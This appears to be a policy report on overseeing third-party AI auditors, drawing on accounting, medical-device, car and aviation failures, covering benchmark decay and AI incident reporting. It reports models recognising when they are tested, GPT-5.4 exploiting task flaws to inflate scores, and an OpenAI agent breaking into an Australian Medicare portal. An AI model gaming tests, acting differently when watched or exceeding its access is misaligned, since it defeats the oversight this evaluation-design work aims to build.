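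Its inspectors look for audits in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still have been correct. The table gives the share of inspected audits with this fault. The figures come from Thomson Reuters, including *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (2025), and from Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

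| Year of inspection | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | – | 8% |

The reports behind the last row, published in August 2026, covered only the six largest firms.

A falling rate of faulted audits can mean better audits or more lenient inspectors. Inspectors faulted 25 of the 54 EY audits they reviewed in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB dings EY, other big firms in new inspections*, but only 5% in 2025, a drop too large to be luck. PwC's improvement, from 10 of 64 audits to 6 of 64 in a year, could easily be chance. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that a mostly new board, with a changed inspection program, released the latest results. But in the same reports, inspectors faulted about a third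 of the audits at BDO and Grant Thornton, so they hadn't stopped looking for problems. Having a second team repeat some of the inspections could settle whether the audits improved or the inspectors became more lenient.

There is better evidence that inspections help. Some countries used to block the PCAOB from inspecting their accounting firms. In a 2016 study of foreign auditors of US-listed companies, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in those countries with auditors the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls.

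KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms' work, and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. This let KPMG revise its paperwork before the inspections. The firm paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI developer that hired a tester's staff could learn about upcoming tests in the same way.

### The attempt to abolish it

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that this part didn't qualify for the procedure that lets budget measures pass with a simple majority, and the Senate dropped it. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reported that the board had "survived an elimination bid in Congress".

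The SEC could change the PCAOB's board without Congress. In July 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, asked the head of the PCAOB to resign, and by early 2026 the SEC had replaced four of the five board members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026. *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025) reports pay cuts of 52% for the chair and 42% for the other members. The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which would be about 12% less than in 2025.

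Atkins has a reasonable argument for limiting the board's spending. *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (King & Spalding, 2026) quotes him as saying the levy "functions as a tax", and somebody accountable should control a tax. But the changes go beyond money. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the board was about to close its office for investors' concerns. The board has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would have the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (*PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, Law360).

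In its plan for 2026 to 2030, the board promises to detect bad audits faster, and Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, says it will aim enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This would make good use of limited staff, but whether careless auditors were punished would depend partly on luck. A careless audit of an honest company does no damage, and the same auditors may have a dishonest client next year. An overseer of AI testers that waited for damage would act far too late to prevent a catastrophe.

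### The PIP breast implants

In March 2010 French inspectors visited Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a manufacturer near Toulon, and found that it had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system since 1997.

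European medical device manufacturers choose and pay their own certifier, known as a notified body, and one certificate lets them sell a device throughout the EU. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body for the French breast implant maker PIP, announced its visits in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that employees hid the evidence that PIP used unapproved silicone before the auditors arrived. The auditors examined PIP's procedures and documents but didn't test the implants.

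Courts took years to decide whether a certifier could be liable to patients. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers, known as notified bodies, had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they saw signs that a device broke the rules. The court left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim that year, but held in a different case in 2020 that patients could in principle sue a certifier. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. France's highest court ordered a rehearing in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021.

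PIP's fraud would be easy to repeat in AI. A developer could give its tester a well-behaved version of Heron and sell customers a different one. PIP's purchase records might have exposed the fraud, because the company bought too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. Records of computing power could similarly reveal a training run that an AI developer hadn't mentioned.

### Fewer certifiers and longer queues

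In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* found problems beyond PIP. They invented a company with a hip implant modeled on one that its maker had recalled, and they found certifiers willing to approve it. From 2013, teams from the European Commission and other member states joined national officials in assessing certifiers. A regulation that took full effect in May 2021 made every certifier apply again under stricter rules. Certifiers must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years.

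The number of medical device certifiers in the EU fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2018. Only about 20 had approval under the new regulation when it took effect. Britain's departure from the EU removed some certifiers, but many small ones gave up or lost authority to certify some types of device. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules and received 1,990 certificates. Certification commonly took more than a year, and doctors warned that manufacturers were withdrawing specialized products, including heart devices for children.

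In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and 2028 for others. By 2025 the number of approved certifiers had recovered to about 50, and that December the Commission proposed simpler rules. The stricter assessments were probably worth having, but the EU was wrong to require new certificates for existing devices before there were enough certifiers to issue them.

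### Four levels of assurance

An AI audit could mean questioning a model for three weeks or having access to everything the developer does for years. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell which kind of audit they are looking at. The cost figures in their proposal are rough guesses.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the auditor sees | What it could still miss | When it might be feasible, as of January 2026 |
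|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The model through a programming interface, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the model's internals, decision records, and staff from several teams | Hidden models and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything relevant, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
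| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, plus the hardware and short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels depended on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues want at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

PIP could have passed something like AAL-1, at which the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. An AAL-2 auditor would check that the model it tested is the one customers use and repeat some of the developer's evaluations. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit, so this level depends on funding reforms that lawmakers have so far avoided.

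A level describes how confident the auditor is, and an auditor can be very confident that a model is dangerous. A developer might advertise that Heron had been "audited at AAL-2" and leave out the result. To prevent this, the rules could require any public mention of the level to include the audit's main conclusion. Somebody would also have to check that auditors don't exaggerate the level of their work.

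### Who would accredit AI auditors?

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) that the processes for training and accrediting AI auditors are still at an early stage. They designed interview questions, a scoring grid and a report template that different assessors could share, and tried them on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing assistance. Materials like these would let an overseer compare two assessors' work, but somebody would first have to adapt them to frontier models.

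Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation. A basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. Organizations would qualify through their accredited staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could do limited technical work, so a graduate student could help run a test without signing its conclusion.

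Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could fine auditors or take away their accreditation. Its inspectors might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Several governments would appoint and remove its board members, and people from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the seats.

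Sharing appointments among governments would prevent what happened at the PCAOB, where one commission replaced almost the whole board. But the US government may well refuse to let foreign governments help choose who disciplines the auditors of American companies. Employees of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions helped write the proposal, and those organizations might one day need this accreditation. These employees know the work better than almost anyone, but others should write the rules for losing accreditation.

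Accountants have moved faster. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint offering, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It includes the usual examination of security controls and AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. AIUC-1 involves thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

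An AIUC-1 audit goes well beyond a check of paperwork, but there are few layers of oversight above the auditor. AIUC itself accredits the auditors, and it also sells insurance for AI agents. If it bears part of the losses, it has a good reason to want accurate tests, but it also earns more when more companies get certified. Desai, who calls the joint offering promising, runs Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited, so her firm can sell what she is praising. An outside accreditation body could check AIUC's decisions. The offering is also aimed at businesses that buy AI agents, and a certificate for a customer-service agent is little evidence of whether a frontier model could help build a weapon.

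### Strict or easy entry

If accreditation is too hard to get, there won't be enough testers, and if it is too easy, it won't show that a tester is competent. Suppose 20 testers apply and 10 are competent. A strict exam passes 6 of the competent testers and 1 of the others, so if 10 developers each need their own tester, 3 will be left without one. An easy exam passes all 10 competent testers and 6 of the others. That is enough for every developer, but 6 of the 16 accredited testers (38%) are incompetent, and a developer that wants a weak audit will look for one of them.

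Stricter control can drive out weaker testers while better ones stay. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left the American market for public-company audits after Sarbanes-Oxley, and that they had been worse on average than the firms that stayed. Accounting could spare that many firms, but AI has perhaps a dozen organizations that can test a frontier model in depth, and fewer that can test one for biological weapons risks.

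A shortage of testers also makes threats to punish them less believable. In 2005 KPMG admitted to helping clients evade taxes and agreed to pay $456 million, but prosecutors didn't put the firm on trial. A conviction might have destroyed KPMG, as one had destroyed Arthur Andersen, and left only three large firms to audit most big companies. Similarly, if only two testers were qualified to test for biological risks, an overseer would hesitate to ban either one. It could instead suspend the tester from one kind of test, or have an outsider supervise its next audits.

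Accrediting testers too easily could be worse than not accrediting them. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A developer could show a court or a customer a worthless certificate as proof that it had taken care. California's new register of AI auditors may face this problem early.

The overseer should probably admit new testers on narrow terms and watch them closely. A new tester could start with only hacking tests and work under a more experienced lead auditor, while the overseer repeats a large share of its first tests. The overseer could then widen or end the tester's permission. This takes more inspectors than an entrance exam, so a government short of money will be tempted to rely on the exam. Europe's queues suggest that any duty to get tested should expand as the number of qualified testers grows.

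### Signs that a tester is getting worse

A tester can decline for years before a disaster exposes it. Five statistics could give earlier warning, and they are easier to interpret together than alone.

| Sign | Warning level or pattern | What AI testers publish |
|---|---|---|
| One client's share of revenue | Above 10–15%, a common limit in other fields | METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers; other testers seem to give no breakdown |
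| Rate of adverse findings | Falls while repeat checks find as many faults as before | Some individual findings, but apparently no rates |
| Disagreement on repeat checks | Rises, or the original results usually favor the developer | Apparently nothing |
| Staff moving to developers | Many leave for a company they recently tested | Apparently nothing systematic |
| Scope exclusions | The list grows, especially at the developer's request | Limits on some individual tests, including METR's |

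The 15% revenue limit is almost impossible for a specialist tester to meet. A tester that worked equally for all six signatories of the September accord would get 16.7% of its income from each. The tester in the earlier budget, with three clients paying about $7 million each, would need about $46 million in total revenue to meet the limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that testers could take on other work. Andersen's experience is a reason to measure the share for each office and senior partner too.

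A low rate of adverse findings might only mean that a tester's clients are careful. An overseer can check whether the tester is careless by repeating some of its tests, as in the Gujarat experiment, but the results are noisy when few tests are repeated. Suppose an overseer repeats ten of a tester's results and investigates if three or more differ. It would investigate a good tester, whose results differ 10% of the time, in 7% of cases. It would investigate a tester that had slipped to 30% in 62% of cases, and so miss more than a third of such testers. Checking again the next year would catch most of those it missed.

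Some movement of staff between testers and developers has to be tolerated, because a tester whose staff never get job offers from developers is probably not very good. A waiting period would help with the worst cases. Sarbanes-Oxley bars a firm from auditing a company whose finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions, and suggest that experts who recently left a developer could work on an audit without leading it.

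AI testers are most open about the scope of their work. METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 described what OpenAI had shared, and it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers the evaluator's identity, the scope, the limits on access and publication, and conflicts of interest such as financial dependence. Disclosures under the standard don't reveal trends across a tester's work. Brundage and colleagues want developers, donors and insurers to pay for public reports, issued at least quarterly, on the quality of audits.

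Accounting firms have resisted this kind of openness. In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted rules that would have made large firms publish figures such as workload and staff retention, but it withdrew the rules three months later, before the SEC had approved them. An accreditation body for AI could require all five figures from its first applicants, while there are still few established firms to object.

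## How can tests keep their meaning as AI changes?

An honest tester with accreditation and secure funding can still report a score that means little, because AI tests can stop being informative within months. This happens when models reach the top score, the answers leak into training data, or models learn to recognize the test. Results also change when a tester gives the same model better tools or more computing time.

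### Tests run out of hard questions

METR measures the length of software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans. It fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. To find that point, METR needs tasks that the model fails.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR expanded its test in January from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger set nearly saturated. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the 228 tasks take people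 that long.

METR also built a new set of tasks with the research group Epoch AI, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished, according to a comment quoted in the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*. In November METR brought in much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

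This is a bigger problem for safety than for marketing. A regulator mostly wants to know what the imaginary model Heron can't do, and a test can only show that if Heron fails some of it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that by early 2026 few tests could still show the limits of what AI can do.

### Leaked answers and broken questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. AI companies quoted scores on it at almost every model release for about 18 months, but in February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create it, stopped reporting them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details for some problems, so it had seen those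 problems in training. Engineers also reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

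Keeping tasks private helps, but lower scores on private tasks don't prove that public ones leaked. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving them out cut the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, although the model's high scores on the public tasks seemed legitimate.

### Models that recognize a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 real conversations. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

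The models answered a direct question, so the scores measure what they can notice when asked. They may not think about it unprompted, or act on it if they do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior. But the paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated.

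Apollo Research found a similar ambiguity in GPT-5.5. It told the model that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release, giving it a reason to fail on purpose. The model still answered correctly. However, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the model's written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. It is unclear whether the model behaved well because it suspected a test or would have done so anyway.

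### Tools, budgets and changing set-ups

The software around a model, often called a harness, gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI describes in guidance published in May how much the harness and the budget of tokens (small chunks of text) can affect test results. When the UK AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million on simulated hacking tasks, performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. A tester who had stopped at 10 million could have badly underestimated what a patient attacker would achieve.

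Scores can also be too high. METR's first calculation gave GPT-5.4 a time horizon of about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours.

Developers often change the set-up between releases. The author of *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, also wrote OpenAI's article about SWE-bench Verified. The post traces how three companies ran that test:

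| Release | Tasks used | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 of 500 | Three tools, including one for planning |
| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool, reasoning switched off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning switched on, average of 25 trials |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort, average of 5 trials |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini on | 477 | Average of 4 trials where OpenAI gave details |
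| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Three tools, average of 10 trials |

Leaving out a few tasks can noticeably raise a model's score. A model that solves 382 tasks scores 80.1% on a set of 477. If it would have failed the other 23, its score on the full 500 would be 76.4%. This 3.7-point gap is more than half of the best models' improvement on this test in the six months before OpenAI dropped it.

In its guidance, OpenAI asks outside testers to state which claim each test supports. To find the most a model can do, testers should use the strongest tools and largest budget that are realistic. To compare two models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget in advance. To test safeguards, they should imitate a determined attacker. Reports should explain how testers checked for leaked answers and broken tasks, and for refusals, cheating and deliberate failure by the model.

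This is good advice, but a developer that tells outsiders how to test can also influence what they find. OpenAI, for example, wants people who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool.

### Crash tests that get harder

Euro NCAP, a group backed by governments, motoring clubs and consumer organizations, has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. As cars improved, Euro NCAP added tests for child safety, pedestrian safety and automatic braking. It announces changes years ahead, and from 2026 it plans to revise its requirements every three years.

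The Fiat Punto earned five stars from Euro NCAP in 2005. Fiat was still selling much the same car in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested it again and gave it zero. The rating fell because the standard had risen, not because the car had become more dangerous. This is why Euro NCAP tells buyers not to compare ratings from different periods.

When a test is announced in advance, carmakers get time to improve but also learn exactly what to improve. In 2012 an American insurers' institute began crashing cars into a barrier at the front corner on the driver's side. Manufacturers strengthened that corner, which broke no rules. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one did equally well.

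An AI testing body could likewise announce that in 2028 it will start testing for, say, attacks on hospital networks. It shouldn't announce the individual tasks, because a developer can train a model on them much faster than a carmaker can redesign a car.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. The software checked signals such as speed and steering wheel position, since a car on laboratory rollers doesn't turn corners. It ran the full pollution controls during tests and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

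Official tests missed Volkswagen's deception for years. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, with a small grant from a nonprofit, put measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit. Regulators investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. Two years later Europe began requiring road tests as well as laboratory tests for new types of car.

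Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, but an AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, so a law against defeat devices would not be enough. Testers also need to see how models behave in ordinary use. Chiodo told Krywko that testers must sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and it would be sensible to combine the two approaches, as Europe combines road and laboratory tests for cars. A tester could check a sample of Heron's real work, with customers' private details removed, and use artificial tests for disasters that haven't happened yet.

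The West Virginia researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars. AI testers should have both privileged access and some ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't identify.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft, but had let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf, including work on MCAS.

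Boeing originally planned for MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but didn't fully update the safety documents it gave the FAA. An international panel later found that information about MCAS had reached the agency in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. The FAA was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

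It is hard for an agency to avoid delegating checks to the manufacturer, which knows its product best. But the agency still needs people who can recognize a bad check and a rule for reopening an approval when the product changes. Suppose a tester examines Heron as a chatbot, and the developer then lets it send payments and run for days unattended. The old result no longer covers what customers use, even though Heron itself hasn't changed.

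### A procedure for maintaining tests

Legislators should set the required outcome and leave the method to a body that can revise it quickly, much as the FRONTIER Act sets a standard for catastrophic risk and leaves test methods to regulation. A law might require that Heron not give a novice substantial help in attacking a hospital, while the testing body would choose the tasks, tools and budget. European car rules, by contrast, prescribed the laboratory test in detail. Its city-driving section dated from 1970, and Europe didn't start replacing the test until 2017.

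The testing body should publish its methods but keep current tasks secret. It could replace a third of the tasks each year, so that none is used for more than three years, and publish the old ones so that outsiders can look for mistakes. Secrecy is difficult when the model runs on the developer's computers, because the developer could record the questions. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR looks for a hosting company that keeps no data when it tests publicly downloadable models. Contracts with developers should also require them to keep no data from the tests, and testers should assume that a task may leak the first time they use it.

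The body should also decide in advance when to retire a test, for example when models from two developers score above 80% or when an audit finds flaws in more than a tenth of the tasks. Otherwise a developer might point out problems only in tests on which its model does badly. A replacement has to be ready when the old test is retired. If a test takes a year to build and lasts eight months, the body must start a new one every eight months and will always have one or two under construction.

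Finally, the testing body should archive the tested models, settings and raw results. When METR enlarged its test, it recalculated scores for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A developer could keep a sealed copy of each tested model and let testers run it on request for ten years. Handing copies to the testing body would be riskier because thieves would have a second place to steal them from.

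Raw results let testers correct old mistakes. METR found an error in its calculations in early 2026, and fixing it lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If METR had kept only the final scores, it would have had to run the tests again. The settings matter even for simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* shows that testing programs word the instructions for the same multiple-choice questions differently. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a shared format and public repository that can store a model's answer to every prompt, though secret tasks would need a private version of the repository.

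### Linking an old test to a new one

Before retiring a test, the body should run the old and new versions side by side on the same models. Suppose three archived models get these scores:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 35 |
| C | 80 | 50 |

Each extra 10 points on the old test corresponds to 15 on the new one, so:

new score = 1.5 × old score − 70

If a score of 74 on the old test required a developer to add safeguards, the equivalent score on the new test is 41. Suppose Heron scored 72 on the old test and its successor scores 65 on the new one. The successor's score is equivalent to 90 on the old test, well above the threshold for safeguards, even though 65 is a lower number than 72.

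The formula becomes unreliable outside the range of the three models. A score of 86 on the new test would convert to 104 on the old one, which is impossible if the maximum is 100. Leaks can also distort the formula. If leaked answers had raised C's old score from 75 to 80, a line fitted to the correct scores would put the safeguard requirement at about 46 instead of 41. Testers should remove leaked tasks before they link the scores.

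When METR changed its test tasks, its results for the same two models changed considerably. On the old tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon 16 times as long as a late-2023 version of GPT-4 (138 minutes against 8.5). On the new tasks, it was 59 times as long (214 minutes against 3.6). The estimates are very uncertain, but anyone who mixed old and new scores could have mistaken a change in the test for a change in AI. METR avoided this by publishing both sets side by side.

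A more advanced method, item-response theory, uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. It can link two tests that share only some tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) applied it to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator that used time horizons to trigger safeguards would need to know this.

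### Keeping people who can judge the results

Testing institutions need people who can notice when a test is becoming outdated, and AI companies want to hire the same people. The ordinary US civil service pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies often advertise research jobs at well over $300,000, not counting shares. If a quarter of a testing team leaves each year, only 32% of the original members remain after four years, compared with 66% if a tenth leaves each year.

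A public testing body probably can't match the best private offers, but it could narrow the gap. Congress has let federal banking regulators set pay above the ordinary scale since 1989. The pay cuts at the PCAOB, which oversees American auditors, show how easily new leaders can reverse higher pay, so the pay rule should be in the statute. The body could also borrow specialists, as INPO does for nuclear plants, and keep them away from tests of their own employers. It should write down why it chose each task and how it settled disputed results, or this knowledge will be lost when staff leave.

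AI can do some of the work of checking tests. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, its automated process, with a researcher making the final judgments, identified 200 broken tasks, while experienced engineers identified 249. The engineers said the main problem was accepting incomplete work in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the automated process. In a test of safeguards, that flaw could let an unsafe model pass.

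AI seems much worse at deciding what to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. AI may soon get better at this, but independence will remain a problem. If testers use a developer's model to grade that developer's next model, the two may share blind spots. Testers should use models from several companies and have people check a random sample of the grades, including those on which all the models agree.

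### Testing the developer instead of the model

Questions about a company stay useful longer than questions about a model. An auditor can ask in 2027 and again in 2047 who has the power to stop a release and whether managers act on warnings from staff. Asking such questions at Boeing might have revealed that important information wasn't reaching the people who needed it.

METR has tried something between the two. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, with far more access than outsiders usually get. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it listed the kinds it couldn't discuss. Readers still have to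 take much of the reasoning on trust, and another tester can't repeat the work from the published version.

Even full access to files may not be enough. Chiodo told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because they mainly need access to people. Auditors at the higher AI Assurance Levels would get access to both files and people.

Still, a well-run company can build a dangerous model by accident, so auditing the company can't replace testing what its models do. But an audit can show whether the company would notice a problem and respond. A sensible system would audit the company every year with fairly stable questions and change the model tests as often as necessary.

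### Is it too early for standards?

Skeptics think that the science of testing is too immature to standardize, and SWE-bench is good evidence for their view. If a law had adopted OpenAI's recommendation in February 2026, companies would now have to report results on a test that OpenAI no longer recommends. Researchers haven't even settled how to test whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Li and colleagues found that choices such as which conversations to include can bias the results of these tests by more than the differences between models.

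The objection is strongest for tests of whether a model has harmful aims. OpenAI's guidance leaves these tests out and calls for more research. When asked about models that hide how they adapt to the person they are talking to, Steinhardt told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." Requiring models to pass a test for harmful aims would mostly create false confidence.

But waiting for mature science would leave each developer free to choose its own settings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, wanted testing science and longer-term standards to develop in parallel (*FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments*, 2025). NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has already published best practices for outside testers, which build on earlier American guidance.

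Regulators could standardize what test reports must record now, and set most of the pass marks later. Every report could state which version of the model the tester examined, with what tools and budget, how many times it ran each task, and how it checked for cheating. These requirements would have been useful in 2023 and will probably still be useful when today's tests are obsolete. The rules should also let a tester report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, as one evaluator has already done, and should specify what happens to the model in the meantime. Otherwise, a developer could treat an inconclusive result as a pass.

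## How should AI incidents be reported, and who should keep the record?

Tests only cover dangers that somebody thought to test for. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website. A test of the agent's hacking skills could have shown that it was able to do this, but probably not that it would during ordinary research. Incident reports can reveal such behavior and show which tests missed it. For example, if the imaginary model Heron passes a test for careless file deletion and then deletes three customers' files, somebody needs to fix the test.

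### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

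| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing "billions" of past runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
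| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office hears about it | 92 |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). A legal deadline could have shortened the 29 days or more between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the time before the discovery, when OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. The government was responsible for the last nine days of delay, which a staffed emergency contact could have shortened.

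### Who should receive a report?

A developer can report an incident to an authority, to a neutral body that keeps names secret, or to the public. People will report different things to each.

| Recipient | Reason to report | Reason to hold back | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, under a legal duty | Avoiding a fine | The report may start an investigation | Serious harm that needs a quick response |
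| Neutral body, in confidence | Protection from punishment | Colleagues may guess who reported it | Near misses and honest mistakes |
| The public | Credit for openness | Lawsuits, bad publicity, help for rivals and attackers | Lessons that customers, researchers and other developers can use |

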